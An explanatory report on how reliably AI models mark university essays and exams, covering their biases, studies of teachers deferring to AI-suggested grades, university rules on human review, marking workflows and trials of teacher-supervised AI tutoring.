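How consistently a model marks the same work depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each fragment of text. OpRaise set it to zero. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* cites an experiment by Xue and colleagues (2026) in which agreement between an earlier Claude model's repeated marks fell from 0.985 at temperature 0 to 0.75 at temperature 1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People who paste essays into a chatbot usually don't control this setting. Xue and colleagues also found that consistent models were not necessarily closer to human graders.

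OpRaise's three models also agreed with one another more than with people. The QWK for every pair of models was above 0.74, while the QWK between the combined AI marks and the human marks was at most 0.61. At least two of the three models gave the same band for over 99% of essays, although all three did so for only 56%. Because the models shared the same biases, their agreement is not a sign that they were right.

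### The pull to the middle

AI models pull marks towards the middle of the scale, and this is the bias that matters most for degree results. On average, every model gave several marks too few to an essay that a person had marked 75, and several too many to an essay marked 50. AI and human marks matched best in the upper 50s and low 60s. OpRaise also measured how far each model preserved the spread of human marks, where 1 means the same spread. Scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Neither prompts designed to prevent this bunching nor combining the models removed it.

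A simple rule illustrates what such a pull can do:

AI mark = 60 + 0.6 × (human mark − 60)

The rule is an illustrative assumption, not OpRaise's own measure. Program A in the earlier example follows it, with the marks rounded.

| Human mark | AI mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 46.8 | A fail becomes a Third |
| 48 | 52.8 | A Third becomes a Lower Second |
| 62 | 61.2 | Stays an Upper Second |
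| 75 | 69 | A First becomes an Upper Second |
| 80 | 72 | Stays a First |

Under this rule, the software gives a First only to essays that a human marker would give at least 77, and fails only those that a human marker would give 26 or less. The history student's 64 would drop only slightly, to 62.4. But the student who wrote the best essay in the class could lose her First, and the university could pass students who have not met the standard, even though the essays stay in the same order.

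A university that knew the rule could reverse it by stretching the marks back out. But real AI marks also contain random errors, and stretching would make those errors two thirds larger. An essay that the software had scored 3 marks too low would end up 5 marks too low.

Part of the pull may come from the human marks, because any mark includes some luck. The essays that a marker gave 75 include more that she marked too generously than too harshly, so a second person marking them without seeing the first mark would probably also average less than 75. OpRaise compared the AI marks for each essay with only one official mark, so its results may exaggerate how much of the pull comes from the models. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because Gemini's marks at Cambridge were only about half as spread out as the human marks. If luck were the whole explanation, it would have to account for most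 of the variation in the human marks.

### Rewards for long sentences and formal English

OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays, and to essays with more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary and more linking words. These effects were small, and vocabulary had the largest, but the same features had almost no relationship with human marks. This doesn't prove that the models were marking style, because essays with a wider vocabulary may also differ in content.

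A better test changes the style and keeps the content the same. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of people who speak English as a second language. Two models, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, marked every version out of 10, with explicit instructions to ignore writing style.

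The models still marked essays down for style. Informal language lowered marks by an average of 1.90 points with LLaMA and 1.20 with Qwen, non-native phrasing by 1.35 and 0.90, and grammatical errors by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically reliable penalty.

The models were older than those OpRaise tested, and the researchers wrote all the answers themselves. They also judged for themselves that rewording the answers had not changed the content. This is easy to confirm for "x = 4" but harder for an argument, which may become vaguer when rewritten in slang. The penalty for non-native phrasing is the most worrying result because international students could lose marks for it in every course, which may also raise questions under equality law.

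The Durham study suggests that AI markers' preference for formal prose does not extend to AI-written prose, so it may not favour students who have a chatbot polish their essays. Human markers gave almost identical average marks to physics essays by students and by AI (66.2 and 66.4), but in nearly all conditions the AI markers gave the AI-written essays lower marks.

### Staff and students on AI marking

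OpRaise also held nine focus groups, in which 14 staff and 11 students read examples of human and AI feedback. The original human comments were about 100 to 200 words long, and the AI comments were three to eight times as long. When the researchers made them the same length, participants found it hard to tell them apart. Once told which was which, they disagreed about which was better. Some liked more detail, while others said long feedback might put them off.

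Participants objected less to the quality of AI comments than to other aspects of AI marking. They tolerated differences between human markers, and some welcomed them as part of academic judgement, but they were less willing to accept variation from AI. A Manchester Metropolitan student said that someone who had worked hard on an essay might feel that nobody "of importance" had received it. A member of staff pointed out that AI would lack the context of the conversations behind a piece of work, an objection that is stronger for supervised projects than for exams that staff mark anonymously.

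Trust was already low, with staff suspecting that universities would use AI to cut jobs and students doubting that they were getting value for money. Some participants thought people would trust "a specialised marking tool" more than "AI marking". If the software is the same, renaming it would increase trust without giving people any better reason for it.

The focus groups included only 11 students, so they can show what concerns exist but not how common they are. OpRaise reports that "some" students would feel cheated if AI marked their work, but in the University of Cambridge's account, a member of the team says "many" would. The project's advisory board, which included students, agreed that people must keep final authority over marks. It accepted AI for spotting errors, checking consistency and flagging essays for another look.

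### Physics questions, plots and programs

Software does much better when an answer can be checked against something definite. The Durham study compared several kinds of task within one subject, and the table shows the range of rank correlations between individual models and human markers.

| Task | Number marked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the official answer | 1,151 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
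| The same questions, without the answer | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| University exam questions, without the answer | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Scientific plots, with the code and text before them | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays, without marking guidance | 55 scripts | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Older AI models, not students, wrote the answers to the school, textbook and exam questions, so Yeadon and colleagues treat those results as an upper limit on what to expect with real student work. Students made some of the plots. All the work was digital, so the markers did not have to read handwriting.

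A physics question usually has a correct value or a recognisable series of steps, and a plot needs sensible axes, units and labels. Human markers can agree on these, and a model can check the work against them. An essay marker must weigh an original argument against thin evidence, or good structure against a missed point, and two experts may reasonably weigh these differently. If a model has nothing definite to check, its mark depends more on the typical mark and the style of the prose.

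Even with physics questions, models can take a reference answer too literally. Without the official answer, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked zero, often because a wrong number looked plausible. With the official answer, that number fell to two, but the number of correct answers that all five models marked zero rose from 9 to 12. Some of these were reasonable estimates or used different wording, and one gave 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

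The researchers also gave the models deliberately wrong solutions. The average error was then 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% when the models had no solution, and some fully correct answers received no marks. A lecturer's mistake in the answer key could therefore cause the same marking error in every script. Human markers can also follow a faulty key, but one of them might work through the problem and notice the mistake.

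The computing exams at KAUST produced the best results for AI. Habibullah and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two human graders by 1.64 marks out of 35, compared with 2.61 between the graders themselves. That comparison favours the software, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. They therefore used a fairer test, which treats the AI as a third grader:

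*d* = (average gap between the AI and each person) − (gap between the two people)

A negative average *d* means the AI's marks differ from the graders' marks less than the graders' marks differ from each other. The average was −0.54 marks for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.37 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 did about as well as a human grader. Claude Opus 5 did worse, at +1.13, but on a second exam, in machine learning with 1,038 students, its marks were closer to the human average than the graders' marks were to each other.

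Gemini 3 Flash was also one of OpRaise's three models, and the one that compressed Cambridge's essay marks to about half their normal spread. The KAUST study used a preview version, but this is unlikely to explain such different results, and the task probably matters more.

AI and human marks can differ even on exams with definite answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six models on about 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay. The highest correlation with the human totals was only 0.58. The questions included proofs and algorithms, where a student can deserve most of the marks despite a wrong answer, or reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The figure is uncertain with so few scripts, but it suggests that questions with a correct final answer can still be hard to mark when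 most of the credit is for the reasoning.

### A correlation of 0.97

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* reports a correlation of 0.97 between AI and human total marks, one of the highest in this research. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of marks lay exactly on a straight line. An instructor at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia compared his own marks with the AI's on 20 computer graphics exams, handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English.

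The AI totals were nevertheless an average of 0.68 marks out of 20 too high. Correlation cannot detect this because it stays the same when every mark rises by the same amount or moves towards a fixed value by the same proportion. The pass mark was 10, so a student whom the instructor gave 9.5 would typically get about 10.2 from the AI and pass. For individual papers, the AI total could be expected to fall between about 0.7 marks below the instructor's and 2 marks above it. Many students were close enough to a grade boundary for this to matter. The system flagged 46 of the 60 papers it marked for human review, mostly because the total was within two marks of a boundary.

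The real agreement may also be weaker than 0.97, because the instructor calculated that correlation after revising some of the marks. He had compared the two sets and changed 19 marks, including eight of his own that he raised to match the AI's. In a separate sample of 15 papers, where he changed no marks, the correlation was still high at 0.95, but the AI's marks averaged 1.18 higher than his.

The results for individual questions fit the pattern from Durham. The AI and the instructor gave identical marks on 99% of multiple-choice answers, but on only 55% to 65% of written, drawing, analytical and evaluative ones. The AI gave credit for some written answers that had the right keywords but not the right idea. For example, on two questions about screen refresh rates, it rewarded students for defining the technical terms even when they had not dealt with the misleading advice in the question.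 Weighted agreement on those two questions was only 0.26 and 0.15, although the AI's and the instructor's total marks were highly correlated.

AI doesn't always err in the same direction, so universities can't simply subtract the error. Without sample essays to guide them, the Durham models marked essays about 14 marks too low, while the Saudi system was too generous.

### What a local test needs

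The wording of the prompt can also change whether models mark too high or too low. At KAUST, Habibullah and colleagues told models to act as harsh teaching assistants, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that did not run. On the computer vision exam, 14 of the 17 open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) then each had an average error of at least 8 marks out of 35. Three gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5 did better, but its error still rose from 2.43 marks to 4.43. On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 more accurate, because it happened to offset their tendency to mark too high.

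Softer prompt wording also has drawbacks. When Sapkota and Murshed asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to give more generous partial credit, the average error in its totals fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but their correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. A department that looked only at average error would choose the more generous prompt, even though its marks were worse at separating stronger students from weaker ones.

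A department should therefore test locally with the exact prompt and model it plans to use, and repeat the test when either changes. Results from elsewhere are a poor guide to which model to choose. Among the 17 open-weight models at KAUST, accuracy on one exam had almost no relationship with accuracy on the other, even though both exams came from the same university.

The department also needs enough very weak and very strong essays in its test. Suppose the test includes ten essays that human markers failed, and the software fails all ten. Software that wrongly passes one failing essay in four would still get this result about 6% of the time. Most modules have few failing essays, so the department would have to collect them over several years, and it may have to do the same for the best Firsts.

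Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model with a university's own marked examples, can help. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 answers that two people had marked. Before fine-tuning, all five did worse than a human grader on both exams. Afterwards, they did at least as well as the human grader on work from students they had not seen, and the harsh instructions barely affected them. The study covered programming and does not show that fine-tuning would work for essays.

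Universities could also let software mark the easy cases and send the rest to people. In the Durham study, disagreement among the five models predicted errors well on the school and textbook questions. If people marked the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most, they would deal with 59% of the total error. For essays, the method was worse than choosing scripts at random. A cautious approach can also leave people with most of the marking. In a calculus exam at ETH Zurich, which the Saudi study describes, Kortemeyer and colleagues (2025) improved the agreement between AI and human marks by keeping only the AI marks in which they had most confidence, but that left about 70% of the items for people to grade.

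All these methods depend on a continuing supply of good human marks from people who have not seen the software's marks. OpRaise warns that this supply may disappear once a university has moved its staff and money elsewhere. The university could then struggle to check whether a new version of the software still marks to the right standard, or to return to human marking if it does not.

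## Does a human check catch the errors in AI marks?

Most universities that allow AI in marking let software help but require a person to decide the mark. This safeguard works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. In the best experiment on the question, teachers corrected only part of an obvious error, and they corrected less of an overly harsh mark when they believed AI had given it.

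### What the rules ask of a marker

The University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* is typical. Staff may use AI to support their evaluation of students' work, but they must review its output and remain responsible for the judgement. They may not let generative AI allocate marks on its own. They should get their faculty's endorsement before using AI, and students can opt out and have only people assess them.

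The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* has allowed AI support for grading since September 2024, with a senior colleague's approval. It also allows AI in moderation, which checks that markers apply the same standard. External examiners should see samples of any work graded or moderated with AI that counts towards the degree. The University of Westminster's *Academic Integrity and Ethical AI Guidance for Colleagues* says the final mark must be the marker's own, and the marker must be able to defend it.

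Deakin University's *AI Principle* calls more broadly for "human-led" decisions, with people responsible for both processes and outcomes. The university's *AI use at Deakin* also bars staff from entering student information into public AI services. Both documents set out general duties rather than a procedure for marking.

Some universities have rules about who reads the student's work. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, published in May 2026, requires a subject expert to read the work and confirm that the mark is accurate, consistent and free of bias. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) sets rules for a pilot year at the London School of Economics (LSE). Teachers should do the primary reading "except in specific circumstances", and AI cannot replace a second marker or moderator.

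The University of Sydney's *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?* sets the strictest rule, banning marks derived from AI at any stage of summative assessment. It allows AI to mark formative work if people regularly review the results. The University of Reading's *AI in Assessment & Feedback* also forbids AI from determining marks.

Many universities have no detailed rule on using AI in marking or feedback. Loughborough University's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025) analyses public guidance for staff at 16 UK universities. One kept AI out of marking or feedback, four allowed it under conditions such as human review, eight offered only principles or advice on designing assessments, and three were silent or unclear. The analysis argues that human involvement is not enough unless the right person has authority at the right point in the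 decision.

The lecturer who skimmed the famine essay and confirmed the software's mark of 64 could claim that he had reviewed the output, as Melbourne requires. He would break Exeter's rule only if skimming doesn't count as reading. Exeter's rule also doesn't specify whether he should read the essay before or after he sees the mark, and the order probably matters.

### How a suggested mark can mislead

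People's estimates tend to be pulled towards a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A lecturer has more reason to stay close to an AI's suggested mark, because it relates to the essay, whereas the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

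Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* reviews research linking it to errors of commission, such as accepting a wrong mark from the software, and errors of omission, such as missing an invented reference because the software did not flag it.

Any number a marker sees first can anchor their judgement, even a colleague's, so the obvious remedy is to hide it until the marker has decided. Automation bias depends on what the marker believes about the source, so training or an accurate record of the tool's mistakes might reduce it. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing people the same wrong mark and changing only the name of whoever gave it.

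### A wrong 5 out of 10

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran this experiment with 1,339 school teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject area, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the work deserved a 2.

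The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. The teachers then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

| | Work worth 8 (5 is too harsh) | Work worth 2 (5 is too lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining error, "colleague" | 1.384 points | 1.930 points |
| Average remaining error, "AI" | 1.584 points | 1.813 points |
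| Raw difference | +0.200 | −0.117 |
| Adjusted difference | +0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI left more of the error in place. The increase was 14% in the raw averages. Goulas and colleagues report an adjusted estimate of 22%, which compares teachers in the same county and subject field and accounts for characteristics such as age, experience and how generously they had graded a practice exercise. Both figures are reasonable because the labels were assigned at random. The confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%, which is wider than the gap between the two figures.

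When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on harsh grades, in either direction. However, in a combined analysis of both versions, the AI label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

A check like this would be a poor safeguard against mistakes, whether they came from AI or a colleague. The suggested grade was 3 points away from the fair one, and the list of correct answers made the error easy to see. Yet teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the grade ended up, on average, 1.4 points away from the fair grade in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one. The AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

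It is unclear how much of the remaining error came from anchoring, because no group of teachers graded the work without seeing a 5. Some teachers may have given credit for effort or disagreed that every answer was worth 2 points. The label still had an effect when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point.

If university markers behave the same way, strong students are most at risk. The University of Cambridge reported that AI systems tend to mark first-class essays too low, and the teachers deferred to AI when its marks were too low.

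### Why teachers deferred, and which ones

After grading, the teachers rated the intent, ability, responsibility and fairness of the grader that had given the 5, and how well they themselves understood the reasons for that grade. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect each of these perceptions accounted for. For harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the researchers analysed each perception separately, and the perceptions overlap.

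The proposed interpretation is that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence. They left a strict AI grade unchanged if the system seemed capable and accountable. They rated a generous AI worse than a generous colleague on all five measures, and these lower ratings were associated with larger corrections.

This part of the study is much weaker than the main result, and Goulas and colleagues themselves call the evidence suggestive. Teachers rated the source after choosing a grade, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. The paper is also inconsistent. One passage attributes the effect to teachers seeing AI as more competent than a colleague, but another reports that they rated the colleague's ability higher in both versions.

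The AI label clearly increased the error on harsh grades, by 0.44 to 0.53 points, among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was small and could have been chance among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those who taught science or mathematics, and those less confident with technology.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that younger, better-qualified and more confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The evidence for that ranking is limited because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, the finding gives universities a reason not to assume that AI enthusiasts will make the best checkers. General scepticism does not seem to be enough protection either. The teachers' average willingness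 to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they still deferred to its harsh grades.

### What the experiment leaves out

The typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, and their grades affected no real students. A university marker has to judge a long essay without a list of correct answers, and has perhaps eighty more to read. Ambiguity and tiredness could make her rely more on the software, while real consequences could make her more careful. Marking tools also usually give reasons for a mark, which might help her find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

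A trial registered by the same researchers, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), would fill some of these gaps. They plan to have about 1,500 school teachers grade short pieces of work with no suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade, some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades will be wrong. Comparing the results with those of the group without a suggestion would show how much error the suggested grade itself causes.

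*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) registers another planned trial, in which 3,000 teachers would mark real handwritten work under different student names. Some would use a chatbot set up to give systematically harsh guidance. Neither registration lists results. In August 2026, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) still described studies of bias and training as future projects. It quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou as saying that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

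### Evidence from other markers

There is less evidence about university staff. Instructors in both the Saudi and NYU studies moved some of their marks closer to the AI's after seeing them, but neither study could show whether they were persuaded by good arguments or anchored by the AI's marks.

*When LLMs Help* (2026) compared a language model with teaching assistants on an undergraduate course in mathematical proof. The model's grades differed substantially from the assistants' grades, although the assistants still found its feedback useful for work with major errors. Anyone checking the model's marks on such a course would have many grading decisions to make, and the study did not test how well they would make them.

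More disagreement with AI does not necessarily mean better oversight. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the level of thinking they required, with an AI classification for comparison. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, though the teachers may have disagreed mainly about the hardest questions. Either way, a university that only counts how often staff change AI marks will not learn whether the changes were improvements.

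The best evidence for showing markers an AI assessment comes from essays by Chinese school pupils learning English. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), AI feedback raised expert markers' QWK (a measure of agreement that penalises large differences most) from 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the AI alone. Novices with AI feedback reached about the level of unaided experts.

This benefit does not contradict the Greek result. The AI in the essay study was about as accurate as the experts, so moving towards its mark usually did no harm, whereas the Greek teachers always saw a wrong grade. Average agreement can rise even if markers accept the software's worst mistakes, because those are rare. That may satisfy a university that wants better marks on average, but it is not enough to support a rule that presents the human check as protection for each student.

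### Responsibility without control

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. Green argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt, because the promise of human oversight reassures people and shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

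Green would require an institution to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. A university could test its oversight on a small scale by taking essays that several people have already marked, attaching suggested marks that are deliberately too high or too low, and counting how many its staff correct. If staff miss most of the wrong marks, the university has no basis for calling their approval a safeguard.

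Universities never demanded such proof of human marking, even though experienced markers often disagree. A department should test its ordinary marking too, but there is more reason to ask for evidence before introducing a marking tool, because the tool can repeat the same mistake in every course that uses it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

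In line with its normal regulations, LSE does not accept challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately. If a marker simply adopted a number from software, the university would treat it as the marker's judgement, and the student could not argue that the essay deserved more. LSE tries to prevent this by forbidding AI from determining marks, but a student has no easy way of knowing whether the marker followed this rule.

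The four conditions for meaningful human control that Viberg and her co-authors adopted come from Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*. They are more demanding than a duty to review the output. Applied to marking, they would mean the following:

- The university states which work the tool may mark and under what conditions, and keeps it out of everything else.
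- Markers and the tool work from compatible pictures of the task. Markers know what the tool received and what its marks mean, and the tool has the information that matters for the judgement.
- A marker's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the result.
- Every mark can be traced to people who knew that they were responsible for it.

Melbourne's rule partly achieves this, because it requires staff to understand the prompts and remain responsible for the judgement. The lecturer with ninety essays would still not meet the third condition, because he lacks the time to check the 64.

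### Which mark comes first

A department can reduce anchoring by changing the order of the work. The table compares four arrangements for 500 scripts.

| Workflow | What the marker sees first | Scripts that people read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mark first | The suggested mark | 500, if the check is a proper one | Anchoring and automation bias |
| Human mark first | Only the script | 500 | Saves no marking time |
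| Two blind marks | Only the script | 500, plus second readings where the marks differ | Misses errors that both make |
| Sample check | Only the script, for the sample | 50 for a 10% sample | Leaves most individual errors in place |

Starting from the AI mark saves much time only if the marker reads less closely, but the software can help direct her attention. Sapkota and Murshed want a grading assistant to tie each score to a criterion and flag uncertain or inconsistent cases for review. This makes checking easier, but the marker may read unflagged scripts less carefully, and these can include mistakes the software made with high confidence.

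If the marker goes first, the software can be used to check her marks. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) takes this approach, comparing AI grades with an instructor's to detect inconsistent marking. A lecturer who became harsher towards the end of the pile might notice her marks falling further below the software's and recheck the later essays. She could also abandon a good mark because the software's is different, so the department should keep a record of her original mark and ask her to explain any change.

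Having the lecturer and the software each mark every script without seeing the other's result protects students better than having a person check the software's marks. If the two marks differ by more than a set amount, a second person should read the script and decide without seeing either mark.

Suppose the lecturer would badly misgrade 20 of the 500 scripts and the software 50. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about two scripts. Comparing their marks could expose 18 of the lecturer's 20 errors, but at least 66 scripts would need a second reading. If she instead started from the software's marks and missed half of its errors, 25 students would have the wrong mark.

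A lecturer and a model may make some of the same errors, because both can mark an unusual argument too low or fluent prose too high. There could also be many more second readings. AI and human marks on the Manchester Metropolitan psychology essays differed by 8.3 on average, so a limit of 5 marks on the difference would probably send a large share of them to another reader. Some universities' rules may also forbid this arrangement. LSE would not accept the software in place of a second marker, though a department could still use it as an extra check.

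### Checking 50 scripts out of 500

Sample checks are the cheapest option, and universities already moderate human marking in this way. Suppose software has marked 500 scripts and badly misgraded 10 of them, and a lecturer checks 50 at random. She will find one of the ten on average. The chance that she finds none is

(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.35

Each fraction is the chance that the next misgraded script is also outside the sample. About a third of the time, the check would therefore find no errors and the department would release all ten incorrect marks.

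This assumes that she recognises every bad mark in her sample. If she sees the software's mark first and has a 50% chance of missing each error, the chance that she finds none rises to about 60%.

A larger sample helps the department detect a problem much more than it helps the affected students. Checking about 130 scripts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but would find fewer than three of the ten errors on average. The lecturer would need to check about 467 scripts to have an even chance of finding all ten, and that would be almost as much work as marking the whole set.

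The department's response to an error therefore matters as much as the sample size. One wrong mark in a sample of 50 suggests there may be around ten among the 500. Correcting that one and releasing the rest would help only the student who happened to be sampled. The department should extend the check, or re-mark the whole set if the errors have a common cause.

The department can also check the scripts whose marks are most likely to be wrong. Because AI pulls essay marks towards the middle, students who deserved a First but didn't get one will tend to have software marks in the high 60s, and students who should have failed will tend to have marks in the 40s. Reading all the scripts in those ranges would find more of these errors than reading a random sample of the same size. The department would still need a smaller random sample of the remaining scripts, because it might be wrong about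 where the errors are. The lecturer should mark all of these scripts before she sees the software's marks, since otherwise her agreement with them would be weak evidence that they are right.

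## How can teachers stay in charge of teaching and feedback?

Marking is a small part of what university teachers do with AI. Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations that educators had with its chatbot, Claude, in May and June 2025, and found that 57% were about developing courses and teaching material, 13% about research and 7% about assessing students. Lecturers who mark every essay themselves may therefore still teach from plans, slides and quizzes that AI drafted.

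This study is more than a year old, and Anthropic conducted it on its own users. Anthropic took conversations from accounts with higher education email addresses and kept only the roughly 1.5% that were about tasks specific to educators, such as writing a syllabus. A conversation in which a professor asked Claude to explain a difficult concept would probably be excluded.

Anthropic also estimated that people worked through the task with Claude in 77.4% of conversations about classroom teaching. They handed the task over in 48.9% of conversations about student records and evaluating students' performance, which Anthropic calls concerning. The 22 early adopters it surveyed at Northeastern University, its partner in the study, thought AI was worst at grading.

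These percentages don't show who made the decisions. A lecturer can request a whole quiz in one message and then rewrite it offline, or discuss a lesson plan for ten messages and accept the last version unread. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how much Claude's responses affected final grades.

### What a teacher has to be able to change

Teachers need different powers for different parts of their work.

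| Part of teaching | What AI can do now | What the teacher must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | Draft a syllabus and learning outcomes | The aims, before anyone builds material on them |
| Preparing material | Draft lesson plans, quizzes, cases and interactive simulations | The level, examples and sources, and any errors |
| Explaining | Answer questions and give hints in a chat | The model's instructions, including how much it gives away |
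| Giving feedback | Draft comments on a student's work | Which points come first, the tone, and whether to comment at all |
| Responding to individuals | Draft advice or a reply to a student | The reply, and whether to take over the conversation |

Aims are the easiest part of teaching to lose control of, because AI-generated material comes with aims built in. Suppose the history lecturer asks a chatbot for a six-week plan on the famine. He wants students to weigh conflicting sources, but the plan has them list the causes, and its quizzes test whether they remember them. He could correct every date on the slides and still end up teaching a course with a different aim from his own, so he should write his aims before asking for material. Viberg and colleagues count teaching uncritically from an AI-generated lesson plan as one way people give up agency.

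Lecturers can't edit a chatbot's replies to students in advance the way they can edit slides. Researchers have tried several ways to keep teachers involved in these exchanges. The two trials with live tutoring took place in schools, so they are weaker evidence about universities.

### Suggestions when the tutor asks for them

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a tool that only the tutor sees. The tutors taught mathematics by online chat to American pupils in grades 3 to 6. Tutors who wanted help could press a button to get three suggested replies, then edit one, generate new ones, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them all.

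The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils between March and May 2024. Pupils whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with access also asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise.

Wang and colleagues originally planned to measure end-of-year test scores. They switched to the lesson tests because pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, and had less consistent exposure to it than expected. They estimate that a full year with the tool might raise the end-of-year score by only 0.024 standard deviations.

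Tutors kept a great deal of control in this design, partly because they used the tool so little. They clicked on it just over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, about once per session. The tool also did nothing until a tutor asked for help, and an inexperienced tutor may not realise when she needs it.

### Approving every message

Google and Eedi, which runs a mathematics learning platform, reversed this arrangement in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Google's LearnLM model drafted every message, and a tutor had to approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. The trial involved 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

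Pupils who got a question wrong received help and tried again. The companies randomly assigned 91 pupils to prewritten hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a tutor working alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM. The table shows the estimated success rates.

| Help received | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
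| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Tutor supervising LearnLM | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils helped by LearnLM under tutors' supervision did about as well on their second try as pupils helped by tutors alone. Their lead of 5.5 points on the next topic is less certain, because the 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. No pupils used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' checking contributed.

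Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, but the model had no record of earlier sessions. The tutors therefore responded to individual pupils in ways that LearnLM did not.

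### What a 74% approval rate can show

A high approval rate could mean that the AI drafts are good or that tutors barely read them. The Google and Eedi trial offers some evidence that the drafts were good. The model received the question, the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception, which made its task easier, and pupils did well. Many edits removed only a single emoji, so tutors were at least looking at the messages, but they could have missed arithmetic mistakes, which are harder to spot.

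The companies report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, but the true number could be higher. They say reviewers searched for errors among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so the audit would have missed any false statement that reached a pupil because a tutor approved the draft unchanged.

Tutors may also have had little time to check. After the trial, the companies ran a simulation in which some tutors played pupils and opened new chats every minute until the working tutors could no longer cope. A tutor alone could manage 2.3 chats at once, and a tutor supervising LearnLM could manage 3.5. Supervised chats took longer, so the number of sessions an hour rose by less, from 35.4 to 41.2.

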